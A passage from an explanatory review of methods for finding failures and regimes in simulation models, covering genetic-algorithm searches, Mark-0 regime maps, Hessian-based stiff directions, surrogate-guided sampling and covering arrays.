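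Finding the failure also depended on having a switch that could turn orphan control off. The original simulator had 125 parameters, and the team added four for the search: three switches for different kinds of orphan control and one for the actions of administrators. They knew from the earlier accident that orphan control mattered. A team without that knowledge might have left the routine permanently on, and no search over the original parameters could then have found a failure that occurs only when it is off.

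### Searching Koala for unknown failures

Two further searches looked for failures that nobody had described. One ran for 205 generations in 14 days. The values associated with failure included an average user timeout of 30 seconds, clusters of 200 or 400 nodes, and network settings that imply slow connections, such as a router every 500 miles instead of every 1,500. A timeout of 120 seconds and one reserved site for the cloud, instead of the two in failing runs, were associated with success. Orphan control was no longer among the values that stood out.

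The team then raised some of the parameter ranges and searched again, for 209 generations in 16 days. Three of the same parameters came up at higher values: a timeout of 90 seconds instead of 30, clusters of 600 nodes, and an average "think time" (the pause between a user's actions) of 1,200 seconds instead of 900. The search seems to have found the same weakness in the new ranges, although it also flagged new values, including several related to the distances between sites.

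These results list values that tend to accompany failure, but they don't show how the failure comes about or which of the values must occur together. Some values may be on the list by chance. A genetic algorithm copies the harmless values in a very bad configuration along with the harmful ones, and after many generations a harmless value can be almost as common among the failures as the harmful ones.

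The comparison also needs successful configurations, which a search for failures tends to avoid. When Mills, Dabrowski and colleagues (2014) presented the work again, they added a fourth search for configurations that served users well. Together, the third and fourth searches produced 42,253 low-scoring configurations and 14,601 high-scoring ones. The user timeout of 90 seconds, the think time of 1,200 and the clusters of 600 nodes were again associated with failure, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to a shortage of good runs. The team still listed sorting the failures into distinct classes as future work.

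These lists may be most useful as advice on settings. An operator who learns that short timeouts and small clusters are associated with unserved users can avoid those settings, even if no one has worked out the mechanism. The team recommends the method only where the schedule allows enough time and failures are expensive.

### Small changes to the Artificial Anasazi model

In *Evolutionary Robustness Checking in the Artificial Anasazi Model* (2010), Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky applied genetic algorithms to an agent-based model whose output can be compared with a historical record. The agents are farming households in Long House Valley, Arizona, where the Anasazi, ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, lived until about 1300. The households grow maize, move when harvests fail, and split when children leave to form their own. The main output is the number of households in each year, which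 archaeologists have also estimated from settlement remains.

An earlier study had calibrated the model by running a grid of configurations and looking for the parameter values that brought its output closest to those estimates. Stonedahl and Wilensky calibrated it with a genetic algorithm, which let them search a wider range of parameters and settings.

They then reversed the search, keeping every parameter within 10 per cent of its calibrated value and looking for the combination that took the simulated history farthest from the real one. An earlier sensitivity analysis had changed one parameter at a time. When the search changed several together, the model produced histories qualitatively different from the calibrated one.

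Changes within the 10 per cent limit can have this effect because they accumulate across parameters. If an output were the product of 12 parameters, raising each by 10 per cent would more than triple it, since 1.1¹² is 3.1, and lowering each by 10 per cent would cut it to 28 per cent of its value. Varying one parameter at a time would never change the output by more than 10 per cent. The real model is not a simple product, and its parameters can also interact in less regular ways, but a large joint effect does not by itself prove that they do.

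The same search exposed a small error in the model's code. Configurations at the edge of the permitted range probably run parts of a program that ordinary settings don't, and a strange result from one of them gives a modeller reason to reread the code. Finding such an error teaches us nothing about the Anasazi, but it is still worthwhile because every earlier result from the faulty code needs to be rechecked.

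### Rare bad runs and the choice of the best configuration

Random seeds complicate calibration, because a few very bad runs can decide which of two configurations has the smaller average error. Suppose one configuration has an error of 900 in 98% of runs and 3,400 in the other 2%. Its true mean error is 950, which is worse than that of a configuration whose error is always 930.

Thirty repeats have a 55 per cent chance of including no bad run, in which case the worse configuration appears better. With 100 repeats, the chance is still 13 per cent. A search increases this risk because it picks the winner from thousands of candidates, and the winner is likely to be one that was run with favourable seeds.

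In a search for failures, the same noise can lead the program to keep sound configurations and discard faulty ones. A sound configuration that draws one unlucky seed may enter the elite and produce descendants that are also sound. A configuration that fails disastrously in two runs out of 100 will usually show no failure in a single run, so the program will discard it.

Calvez and Hutzler suggest a compromise for the first of these problems. Their program usually runs each configuration once per generation, but every third generation it runs each one more times to get better estimates. It also replaces only a quarter of the population at a time and always keeps the best, so a configuration that scored well by luck is soon retested. This does little for rare failures, because a configuration is retested only if its first score keeps it in the population. To find those, a modeller could score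 each configuration by its worst run instead of its mean, but even 30 runs would have only a 45 per cent chance of catching a failure that occurs two times in 100, and the search would take 30 times as much computation.

### What follows from a search that finds nothing

A single reproducible failure proves that the failure region exists and that earlier exploration missed it, however the modeller chose the configuration. The Anasazi result therefore stands even if the genetic algorithm was an inefficient way to reach it, and anyone with the model can check it by rerunning the configuration.

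If a genetic algorithm found no failures in 100,000 runs, the rule of three would not support an upper limit of 0.003 per cent on the share of the space that fails. The rule assumes independent random configurations, but a genetic algorithm chooses each generation based on the results of the last. Only the random configurations would count. The first generation of the Koala search contained 200 of them, enough for a limit of 1.5 per cent if none of them failed.

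A determined search that fails to break a model counts in the model's favour, more so if the same search has broken similar models before. But failures may still exist if the search's objective had no gradient leading to them. "Test", the word Miller's working paper uses for what the method does to a model's structure and robustness, is therefore better than "validated", the word in the published abstract. Mills and colleagues hope to identify regions of Koala's parameter space "where no failure scenarios can be found", which is accurate if it isn't read as a claim that none exist there.

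The people who set up the search also decide what it can reach. In Barltrop (2010), an account of genetic algorithms that choose test cases, the test team controls coverage through what it includes in its model and sets the search's priorities through the scoring function. Koala's score counted only unserved users, so a cloud that served everyone but lost their data would have registered no failure, and the search would have moved away from it. Mills and colleagues plan to repeat their searches with other definitions of anti-fitness, for much the same reason that a checkerboard modeller should record more than segregation.

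A sensible study would therefore use both methods. Random runs put a limit on what remains unseen, and directed searches with several different scores can find failures too rare for random runs to hit. The worst of the random runs can also serve as the first parents in the directed searches.

### Whether the failing combinations could occur

One objection to these searches is that they find failures nobody will ever meet. A program that searches for the worst result will push parameters to the ends of their ranges, where the modeller may have allowed values that no real system has. It will also combine values without regard to whether they occur together. Very impatient users, tiny clusters and a slow network may each exist, but perhaps no company would run a cloud with all three.

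The part of the objection that concerns extreme values does not apply to the 10 per cent test on the Artificial Anasazi model. Few parameters in a model of a society that disappeared seven centuries ago are known to within 10 per cent, so a modeller who trusts the calibrated value can hardly rule out values close to it. The same is true of World3. Donella Meadows, one of its builders, wrote in a passage quoted on Wikipedia that some of its parameters are "pure guesses that are perhaps only of the right order of magnitude", which makes their uncertainty far larger than 10 per cent.

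The part about combinations is harder to answer. If a model has 12 parameters, a box that extends 10 per cent either side of the calibrated values has 4,096 corners, and the search picks the worst point it can find in the box. Suppose the true values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere in the box. If a failure requires all 12 to be off by at least 5 per cent in the harmful direction, its probability is one in 4¹², or about one in 17 million. If it requires only three to be off in this way, the probability is one in 64, and most users of a model would want to know about it. Such failures could be more likely than these figures suggest, because one mistaken source, such as a wrong estimate of maize yields, can push several parameters the same way.

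To distinguish such cases, a modeller has to measure the failure region after finding it. One way is to return the parameters to their calibrated values one by one and see which of them the failure depends on. Another is to draw random configurations from the full parameter ranges and count how many fail. A few hundred runs are enough to tell a failure that affects one configuration in 64 from one that affects almost none. The genetic algorithm's own runs can't be used for this count, because the algorithm selects for configurations that fail.

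## Regimes of a model economy and the parameter combinations that reveal them

A directed search needs a score, so its designers must decide in advance what counts as failure. The alternative is to look for every qualitatively different kind of behaviour a model can produce, and decide afterwards which are failures. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013) argued for this approach in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* and tried it on Mark-0, a small simulated economy.

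### The Mark-0 economy

Mark-0 simplifies an earlier model, Mark I, in which firms and households are both agents. It keeps the firms as individual agents, usually 5,000 or 10,000 of them, but treats all households as one pool of savings, wages and spending. Each time step can stand for a quarter of a year.

1. Households budget a fixed fraction of their savings and wages for spending, and divide it among the firms. The more sensitive they are to price, the more of it goes to cheap firms.
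2. A firm with more demand than it can meet hires workers, and raises its price if the price is below average. A firm with unsold goods fires workers, and cuts its price if the price is above average.
3. Firms pay wages and pass part of any profit to households. A firm that runs out of money borrows.
4. A firm defaults when its debt reaches Θ times its wage bill. Either a healthy firm pays off the debt, or the defaulting firm closes and households bear the loss. Closed firms restart later at random times.

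This economy has no external shocks, so any crisis comes from the model's own rules. The basic version has nine parameters besides the number of firms, but Gualdi and colleagues found that two largely determine which of four long-run regimes the economy enters. These are the debt limit Θ and *R*, the speed at which firms hire when demand exceeds output divided by the speed at which they fire when demand falls short.

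| Regime | Hiring ratio *R* | Debt limit Θ | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unemployment | below a critical value | any | nearly everyone |
| Residual unemployment | above it | low | steady, up to about half the workforce |
| Endogenous crises | above it | intermediate | near zero, with sharp, almost regular spikes |
| Full employment | above it | high | close to zero |

The crises arise because, above the critical ratio, firms hire more workers than they can afford, and their debts rise towards the limit. When the most indebted firms default, households bear much of the cost and spend less, which pushes the remaining firms towards the limit faster. After the wave of bankruptcies, most firms start again with money in hand at about the same time, so they also approach the limit together. Gualdi and colleagues call this regime "genuinely surprising", since the model has no explicit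 rule for crises. A directed search scored on average unemployment could easily have missed this regime, because unemployment is near zero most of the time.

### Mapping regimes before calibrating

Gualdi and colleagues propose that modellers should first map the regimes of any agent-based model, and the boundaries between them, before calibrating it against observed data. Well inside a regime, small changes to the parameters have small effects, but near a boundary they can turn one kind of economy into another. Without the map, a modeller can't tell whether a calibrated model is close to a boundary. The map also shows which parameter values lead to absurd outcomes and can be left out of the calibration.

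A similar change took place in physics, according to the review *Emergence* (2025). Theorists of strongly interacting electrons used to study a model only at the parameter values they thought relevant to a particular material, but now they commonly map the model's regimes.

Mapping the regimes requires long runs as well as many configurations. In Mark I, unemployment jumps from a low level to 100 per cent once the baseline interest rate passes 2.1 per cent. Between 2.1 and 3.1 per cent, however, the collapse is so slow that the averages still showed intermediate unemployment rates after the researchers had discarded the first 50,000 time steps. A shorter run would have put these configurations in the wrong regime. But each time step is a quarter, so 50,000 steps are 12,500 years, and a collapse this slow matters little to a central bank.

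Bouchaud (2024), one of the physicists behind Mark-0, describes a rival approach in *Navigating through Economic Complexity*. The economist Doyne Farmer and his collaborators load a model with as much detailed data as possible and run it only for a short time. Bouchaud credits them with remarkable results on the British economy in the months after the Covid lockdown, but he finds the long-run behaviour of such models less convincing. He wants a map of the regimes first for long-run questions, such as whether an economy can generate its own crises. For a forecast a few months ahead, a map of long-run regimes may not be worth making.

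A map of two parameters also holds the others fixed. Gualdi and colleagues say that the other parameters move the boundaries without changing the overall picture, but one of their results is an exception. When a firm defaults, it closes at the households' expense with probability *f*, and otherwise a healthy firm rescues it if one can afford to. At the settings they tested, the crisis regime disappeared once *f* was about 0.81 or lower, and residual unemployment gradually gave way to full employment. A map of *R* and Θ drawn at *f* = 0.5 would therefore have shown three regimes, without the crisis regime.

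### How to find stiff and sloppy directions

A modeller can map two parameters with a grid, but not 14. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues, 2021) uses a four-step method from systems biology to find the parameter combinations that most influence the output.

The modeller begins by measuring how far the output moves when the parameters change. Let Φ be a configuration and δ a change to it. The loss between the two is

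*L*(Φ, δ) = (1 / 2*SKT*) Σ [(*y*(Φ + δ) − *y*(Φ)) / ‖*y*(Φ)‖]²,

where *y* is an output at one moment of one run, ‖*y*‖ is its typical size, and the sum runs over *S* seeds, *K* outputs and *T* time steps. The loss is zero when δ is zero and grows as the two sets of runs diverge.

Next comes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at δ = 0. The derivatives are with respect to the logarithms of the parameters, so that a 10 per cent change counts equally for an interest rate and a debt limit. Because the loss is a sum of squares that are all zero at δ = 0, the formula needs only first derivatives of the output:

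*H*ᵢⱼ = (1 / *SKT*) Σ (1 / ‖*y*‖²) × (∂*y* / ∂log Φᵢ) × (∂*y* / ∂log Φⱼ).

The modeller estimates these by running the model with each parameter in turn set about 10 per cent above and below its current value. With *P* parameters, that takes 2*P* configurations, each run for every seed.

The eigenvectors of this matrix are *P* directions in parameter space, all at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ that gives the rate at which the loss grows along it. For a short step of length *d* along the *i*th eigenvector,

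*L* ≈ ½ λᵢ *d*².

Directions with large eigenvalues are stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are sloppy.

If ℓ is the largest loss that nobody would notice, one can move a distance *d* = √(2ℓ / λᵢ) along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ without a visible change. An eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller therefore allows a step 100 times longer.

Hiring and firing in Mark-0 make a simple example. When firms have no debt limit, only the ratio of the two speeds decides the regime; their absolute values merely change how fast output fluctuates. Suppose the output is average unemployment and depends only on that ratio, and so on the difference between the two logarithms. The Hessian is then proportional to

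| | Hiring speed | Firing speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Hiring speed** | 1 | −1 |
| **Firing speed** | −1 | 1 |

One eigenvector raises the hiring speed and lowers the firing speed by the same proportion, and its eigenvalue is 2 on this scale. The other raises both speeds by the same proportion, and its eigenvalue is zero. Varying one parameter at a time would show that both speeds matter, but not that equal proportional changes to them cancel out.

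### What the directions look like in Mark-0

Naumann-Woleske and colleagues applied the method to a later version of Mark-0 with 14 parameters, including a baseline interest rate. They used 20 seeds and 30,000 time steps. With all outputs included, two eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, most of which were about one hundred-thousandth of the largest. By the square-root rule, producing the same change in output requires moving about 300 times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest.

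That figure describes the slope at one configuration, so it doesn't reliably predict the effect of actually moving that far. If a sloppy move involved only one parameter, matching the effect of a 10 per cent stiff move would mean multiplying that parameter by more than ten trillion. The smallest eigenvalues are also the hardest to estimate, so the true spread may be wider.

Many models are sloppy in this sense. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) reports that in models with about ten parameters, the largest eigenvalue is commonly over a million times the smallest, with the others spaced almost evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues found this pattern in the standard equilibrium models of macroeconomics they examined, whose stiffest directions mostly involve the size and persistence of outside shocks. Mark-0's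 spectrum instead has a gap, which they attribute to the model's regime boundaries, since crossing one changes the output far more than any move within a regime.

To test this, they used unemployment as the only output and took single steps, of length 1 in the logarithms of the parameters, from a configuration in each of three regimes. A step in the stiff direction from full employment led to residual unemployment, and one from full unemployment led to endogenous crises. A stiff step from residual unemployment did not change the regime but raised unemployment sharply. Steps of the same length in sloppy directions changed almost nothing. When they varied only the debt limit and the interest rate, the stiffest direction generally lay along the shortest path to the nearest regime boundary, even from some distance away.

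The analysis also found an influential parameter that the earlier study had missed, the fraction of their money that households budget for spending. Gualdi and colleagues had identified the influential parameters by hand and kept this one at one half in their main runs. Finding it is probably the best evidence that modellers can use the method to learn something new about a model they already know well.

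Naumann-Woleske and colleagues also warn that varying one parameter at a time may miss what matters, because the stiff directions combine several parameters. By their own figures, this is a minor problem for the stiffest direction. The cosine of the angle between that direction and the nearest single-parameter axis is between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the regime. A small change to that one parameter therefore produces at least 66 to 96 per cent (the cosine squared) of the loss from an equally long step in the stiffest direction. The warning applies better to the second direction, where the cosine falls as low as 0.44.

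### A walk along the stiff directions

Naumann-Woleske and colleagues turned these findings into an algorithm that walks through the parameter space.

1. From a chosen starting configuration, the program estimates the Hessian and keeps the two stiffest directions, with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂.
2. It picks the first direction with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) and the second otherwise. Near a single boundary λ₁ dominates and the choice is almost certain. Where the two are similar, it is close to a coin toss.
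3. An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so the program has to choose which way to go along it. On the first step it tries both ways and keeps the one that changes the output more. Later it reverses the sign only if the walk would otherwise turn back by more than 165 degrees, which stops it from hopping to and fro across one boundary.
4. It moves between 0.3 and 1 in logarithms, so no parameter changes by more than a factor of about 2.7, and then returns to the first step.

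When the researchers varied two parameters, the debt limit and the interest rate, the algorithm found all four regimes from only one of three starting points, although the abstract claims that it "recovers all possible dynamics of the unemployment rate". The walk that found all four began at a low debt limit and a very low interest rate. Another began in full employment and found residual and full unemployment within three steps, but missed the crises, which occupy only small pockets of the plane of the two parameters. The third found residual and full unemployment before it moved to extreme interest rates.

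With all 14 parameters free, the case the researchers designed the method for, the walk from the first starting point no longer reached full employment. The walk from the third never left residual unemployment. The paper's conclusion nevertheless says that the algorithm recovered the four regimes "both in low and high-dimensional cases". The researchers could check only for regimes that earlier work had identified, so even a walk that visited all four might have missed other behaviors of Mark-0.

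The walk also did not save computing time over ordinary sampling in the one reported comparison. Eight steps with two parameters take at least 8 × 2 × 2 × 20 = 640 runs, because each parameter needs a higher and a lower value and each configuration needs 20 seeds. A Latin hypercube sample needed about 29 configurations, or 580 runs with the same number of seeds, to find all four regimes, including the crisis regime that two of the three walks missed.

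The researchers expect the walk to gain the advantage over sampling as the number of parameters grows. The number of runs the walk needs rises in proportion to the number of parameters. With 14 parameters, each Hessian takes 560 runs and about 45 minutes on a fast desktop processor, so eight steps take 4,480 runs and six hours. Whether the number of runs needed for sampling rises faster depends on how many of the added parameters affect the regimes. The same 4,480 runs would be enough for a Latin hypercube sample of 224 configurations with 20 seeds each, but the researchers give no result for such a sample in 14 dimensions.

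### Why a local measure misses distant regimes

The Hessian gives Mark-0's stiff directions at one configuration only, and they change from regime to regime, so a modeller can't find them once and lay a grid along them. If the same two or three combinations of parameters governed the model everywhere, a grid with ten values along each would need at most 1,000 configurations, against 10¹⁴ for a grid over all 14 parameters. In the 14-parameter walks at least five parameters never moved, from which Naumann-Woleske and colleagues infer that the regimes vary in about nine dimensions.

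The other difficulty is that a Hessian contains no information about behaviour beyond the runs used to estimate it. For example, the crisis regime disappears when *f*, the probability that households pay for a default, is 0.81 or lower. A second model could match the first at every value of *f* up to 0.81 but never have crises above it. At *f* = 0.5 the two models would have the same Hessian, so nothing calculated from it could reveal which one has the crises. *Using Local Large Language Models to Build Reproducible and Differentiable ODE Parameter Estimation Pipelines* (2025), which applies the same kind of analysis to differential equations, calls it a "local, quadratic diagnostic".

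In Mark-0, the stiff directions point towards some boundaries well beyond the range of the Hessian's runs. They can do so when the output starts to change before the boundary is reached, as residual unemployment does when it rises near the critical hiring ratio. If the output doesn't change beforehand, as at the edge of the checkerboard's frozen regime, the walk would have no more guidance than a genetic algorithm has when every configuration gets the same score. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026) makes a related criticism of a study of an electricity generator, whose method did not explain why the well-determined directions lined up with six individual parameters, or when they would not.

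The walk can also jump over small regimes, because each step is at least 0.3 in logarithms. A step that changes only one parameter therefore multiplies or divides it by at least 1.35. Shorter steps would reduce the risk of missing a regime but require computing more Hessians.

Naumann-Woleske and colleagues attribute their poor results with 14 parameters to the loss function, which compares two unemployment histories moment by moment. If a small change in parameters makes crises slightly more frequent, the spikes in unemployment no longer line up. The loss is then large even though both economies are in the same regime, so the walk follows a change in crisis frequency as if it led to a new regime. They suggest comparing the distributions of outcomes instead, using more outputs, adding some randomness to the steps, and starting short walks from many sampled configurations. The last change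 would help most in reaching distant regimes, because the sample does not depend on local slopes.

Others have proposed ways around both weaknesses. *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes summarising each configuration by statistics such as how unpredictable its output is over time, and looking for sharp changes in those statistics across the parameter space. This method should treat two economies as alike if they have similar crises at different dates. In power engineering, *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* extends the analysis beyond one point by following geodesics, the straightest possible paths across the surface formed by all of a model's outputs. Computing these paths requires output that varies smoothly with the parameters, so the method is least suited to models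 that jump between regimes.

### Later claims and larger models

In his 2024 essay, Bouchaud again puts mapping the regimes first and recommends using stiff directions to do this when a model has many parameters. He says that the algorithm recovered Mark-0's four regimes and "should apply universally", but doesn't mention the walks that missed some of them. He still lists more complex agent-based models, which often have hundreds of parameters, for further work. Knicker, who worked on the original study, repeats the claim that the algorithm recovered all of Mark-0's regimes in the doctoral thesis *A Complex Systems Perspective on Economic Modelling*.

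The essay's case for maps is stronger than its case for the walk. In one example, a simulated central bank steadies the economy when it reacts moderately to inflation and unemployment, but past a sharp boundary, stronger reactions cause large swings in unemployment. Standard equilibrium models, by contrast, imply that the bank should respond strongly. Bouchaud adds that Mark-0's rules are reasonable only while the economy behaves normally, because firms and central banks would change their behaviour in a collapse. The map may therefore be a fair guide to where a stable economy becomes unstable, but not to what happens afterwards.

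*Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) examines a larger, demanding model of growth and business cycles by varying one parameter at a time, with enough runs at each setting to reach a stated precision. Financial and structural parameters had the strongest effects, and unemployment was the most sensitive output. The parameters that control how agents switch between ways of forming expectations had little effect on their own. Varying parameters one at a time can't show whether they matter in combination. An analysis of stiff directions would have tested this.

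## Tests of adaptive sampling, surrogate models and covering arrays

A Hessian describes a model near one configuration. A modeller can instead train a surrogate model on runs from anywhere in the parameter space. The surrogate is fast enough to evaluate millions of times, and the modeller can use it to decide where to run the slow model next, which statisticians call adaptive sampling or active learning.

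### Choosing the next runs

The procedure is a loop.

1. Run the model on a modest spread of configurations, usually a Latin hypercube sample.
2. Train the surrogate on the results.
3. Use the surrogate to predict the outcome at a large pool of untried configurations. Pick those where the prediction is least certain, or where the output changes fastest between neighbouring runs.
4. Run the model there, add the results to the training data and go back to step 2, until the surrogate is accurate enough or the budget runs out.

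Lamperti, Roventini and Sani (2017) point out in *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates* that random and Latin hypercube sampling are both limited because the modeller chooses all the points before seeing any results. On a nearly full checkerboard, for example, the model freezes below some tolerance and segregates above it. Locating that threshold to within a thousandth of the range takes about 1,000 evenly spaced runs. If the seed makes no difference, a modeller who runs the two ends of the range and then repeatedly runs the midpoint of the interval that still contains the threshold needs only twelve. With several parameters, the threshold becomes a surface and takes many more runs to trace, but adaptive sampling still places those runs where the outcome is uncertain.

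Many of these studies use a random forest as the surrogate. It consists of several hundred decision trees, each sorting configurations through yes-or-no tests, such as whether the tolerance is below 0.4. The trees differ because each trains on a different random part of the data. The forest's prediction is the majority vote, and a close vote means the prediction is uncertain. Edali and Yücel (2019), in *Exploring the behavior space of agent-based simulation models*, combined random forests with this kind of sequential sampling. The main alternative, kriging, interpolates smoothly between runs and estimates its own error, but Lamperti and colleagues say that it cannot efficiently handle more than about a dozen parameters.

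### Runs that crowd around a known boundary

Kulkarni, Krejci and Chen (2026), in *Mapping Complex Agent-Based Model Parameter Spaces Using Metamodels and Mixed Adaptive Sampling*, compared purely sequential sampling with a mixed algorithm for choosing the next run. They trained random forests on the Segregation model, which descends from Schelling's checkerboard, and on a larger simulation of a crowd-logistics platform, which recruits members of the public to make deliveries. Sequential sampling could bunch points in the most nonlinear regions and leave too much of the space unexplored. The mixed algorithm, which *Adaptive surrogate models for parametric studies* (2019) traces to Eason and Cremaschi, covered the space more broadly and still sampled the complicated regions closely.

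A simple mixed score shows why. Each candidate configuration gets up to one point for uncertainty, 4*v*(1 − *v*), where *v* is the share of trees that vote for freezing, and up to one point for its distance from the nearest earlier run. A candidate on a well-sampled boundary, with the vote split evenly and a distance of 0.1, scores 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. A candidate in an empty corner, where 95 per cent of the trees agree and the distance is 1, scores 0.19 + 1 = 1.19 and gets the next run. If only uncertainty counted, the boundary candidate would win by 1 to 0.19, and the boundary would keep winning as long as the vote there stayed close.

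If all the trees agreed about the corner, it would score 1 and rank below the boundary even under the mixed score. Trees with no data from a corner are likely to agree about it, because they extend the pattern of the nearest runs into it, whether or not the pattern holds there. The choice of where to sample therefore depends on the weight given to distance, which a modeller has to set without knowing how the simulation behaves in the empty corners.

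Moving runs to one part of the parameter space leaves fewer for the rest. *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* (2026) reports this trade-off in its title, for surrogate models that predict whether a slope will hold.

Only the exploratory runs help to find unknown failures, and their chance of hitting a failure region depends on the number of runs and the region's size, as with any other spread of points. If 1,000 of 2,000 runs go to exploration, they have about a 6 per cent chance of hitting the six-parameter region described earlier, which fills 0.0064 per cent of the space. The other 1,000 runs will mainly sharpen the boundaries of regions already found.

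### Regime boundaries in three models that can collapse

ten Broeke, van Voorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Surrogate Models to Analyse Agent-Based Models*, used adaptive sampling to locate boundaries that they already knew to exist. Their test cases were a set of predator-prey equations, an agent-based model of competition for a shared resource, and an agent-based model of a Philippine tuna fishery. Each has a tipping point beyond which the population or fishery collapses.

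They began with a Latin hypercube sample of 1,000 configurations and trained a support vector machine, which classifies a new configuration by its similarity to earlier ones. In each later round, they ran one new configuration close to each of the 20 training configurations with the largest prediction errors. They tested the classifier on another 1,000 runs that were never used for training. They stopped sampling when the classifier's F1 score passed 0.9 or the budget ran out. F1 combines the share of predicted collapses that are real with the share of real collapses that the classifier predicts.

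That target is suitable for mapping the main boundary but not for finding small failure regions. Suppose collapse occurs in one large region covering 20 per cent of the parameter space and in a separate island covering 0.5 per cent. A classifier that misses the whole island but gets everything else right has an F1 score of about 0.99. About five of the first 1,000 runs would fall on the island and show up as errors, but sampling would stop before anyone investigated them.

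After separating the regimes, ten Broeke and colleagues trained a second surrogate to predict the size of the output within one of them. They found that the parameters that influence this size differ from those that determine which regime the model enters. A modeller who drops a parameter because it hardly changes a healthy fishery's catch may therefore remove one that determines whether the fishery survives.

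### Cutting the space down

Some modellers use early runs to discard whole regions of parameter space, then concentrate later runs on the rest. Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* with a model of foxes and bandicoots on a grid of 60 by 60 patches. The model has 13 parameters, including the growth rate of grass, how far animals see, and how much people hunt. A run lasts 1,000 steps and ends with both species extinct, only the bandicoots alive, or both species alive.

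A Latin hypercube sample of 650 configurations, with five seeds each, gave 3,250 runs. Both species died out in 60 per cent of the runs and coexisted in 13 per cent. In a decision tree trained on the results, extinction was the usual outcome where hunting zones covered more than about 31 per cent of the grassland and the bandicoot quota there was above 18 per cent. With less hunting land, extinction was usual if bandicoots gained fewer than four units of energy from a meal.

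The team then narrowed three ranges, capping the hunting zones at 30 per cent and the quota at 20 per cent, and raising the minimum energy gain from 1 to 5. In a new sample of 650 configurations with 20 seeds each, 58 per cent of runs ended in coexistence.

The cut removed much more of the parameter space than the tree's rules excluded. The tree's hunting rule applied only when both values were high, but the team capped each value separately, which also excluded every configuration with only one high value. The remaining space is 0.3 × 0.2 × 15/19, or 4.7 per cent, of the original volume. Coexistence occurred in 58 per cent of that, which is 2.7 per cent of the original space, compared with 13 per cent in the first sample. By these figures, about four-fifths of the coexistence lay in the discarded part. The team can still use the second sample to study what drives coexistence under light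 hunting, but not to test whether the same factors matter where zones are large and quotas small.

Saves and colleagues trained a neural network on the second sample to predict how a run would end. It was right 80.1 per cent of the time in cross-validation, which tests a surrogate on data held back from training. Always guessing coexistence would have scored 58 per cent. The team estimated a ceiling of 89.6 per cent, the share of runs that match the median outcome of their configuration, because no surrogate can predict the effect of a seed.

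Estimating such a ceiling takes many seeds, because too few make it look higher than it is. If a configuration has two equally likely outcomes, the more common one accounts on average for 69 per cent of the results in five runs and 59 per cent in 20. The ceiling for the first sample, estimated with five seeds, was 95.3 per cent, and part of the drop to 89.6 per cent may come from the extra seeds rather than the new ranges. The network made most of its mistakes along the boundary between coexistence and the loss of the foxes, where someone setting a quota would most need a correct answer.

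### Ruling out regions that do not fit the data

Observed data can also give researchers a reason to discard a region of parameter space. *Model Exploration of an Information-Based Healthcare Intervention Using Parallelization and Active Learning* (Kaligotla, Ozik and colleagues, 2020) studies a programme in Chicago that gave patients a personal list of local services, from food banks to fitness classes. Its model follows 802,191 simulated residents hour by hour as they move among 4,903 places and share what they know. Each run takes so much computation that the team ran the model on high-performance computers and used a random forest to choose which configurations to try.

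The forest separated configurations that might reproduce the weekly number of visits to ten real clinics from those that could not. The team refitted it after each round of runs, which made the division more accurate. They compare this to history matching, a method from oil-reservoir and climate modelling. History matching usually discards a configuration only if the gap between prediction and observation is large compared with all the known sources of error, including the surrogate's own. A surrogate with very uncertain predictions therefore discards little, which protects against rejecting a region because of a bad prediction.

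"Implausible" here means incompatible with the chosen data. The team picked stable periods from each clinic's record by hand, partly to avoid "tail events", which lay outside the model's scope. This is reasonable for calibration, but a configuration that fits stable periods may behave badly in a crisis. A discarded configuration may also describe future conditions even if it fits no past week, so a modeller looking for failures would want to sample some of the discarded space too.

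### How a covering array works

Covering arrays need no surrogate model or earlier runs. The modeller gives each parameter a short list of values and chooses a strength, *t*. The array is a list of configurations in which every combination of values of any *t* parameters appears at least once. If *t* or fewer specific values are enough to trigger a failure, at least one configuration contains them.

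Three parameters with three values each make 27 configurations. Nine are enough for *t* = 2, as this array for a checkerboard model shows.

| Tolerance | Vacancies | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| low | few | small |
| low | medium | medium |
| low | many | large |
| middling | few | medium |
| middling | medium | large |
| middling | many | small |
| high | few | large |
| high | medium | small |
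| high | many | medium |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of values. The top row combines low tolerance with few vacancies, the frozen combination that one-at-a-time variation missed. A failure that also required a large neighbourhood would go undetected, because the table contains only nine of the 27 three-way combinations.

The savings grow with the number of parameters. *Predicting ABM Results with Covering Arrays and Random Forests* (Olsen, Raunak and Kuhn, 2023) gives the example of ten parameters with two values each. There are 1,024 possible configurations, but 13 are enough to include every combination of values for any three parameters. A random configuration has a 1/8 chance of containing a given three-way combination, so 13 random configurations would miss it 18 per cent of the time. On average, they would miss about 169 of the 960 three-way combinations.

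### The Heat Bugs experiment

Olsen and colleagues tested covering arrays on Heat Bugs, a small agent-based model by Uri Wilensky. Its agents give off heat and move about a grid in search of their preferred temperature. An agent's unhappiness is the difference between that temperature and the temperature of its square. Heat spreads to neighbouring squares and slowly dissipates. The model has eight parameters, and even with the number of agents fixed, the other seven allow about 11 trillion valid configurations.

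A covering array with *t* = 2 reduced these to 33,551 configurations. The team ran each with four seeds for 25,000 steps and trained random forests on the results. For the test, which was larger than most tests of surrogates, they ran an array with *t* = 3. It has about 3.97 million configurations, none of which were used in training.

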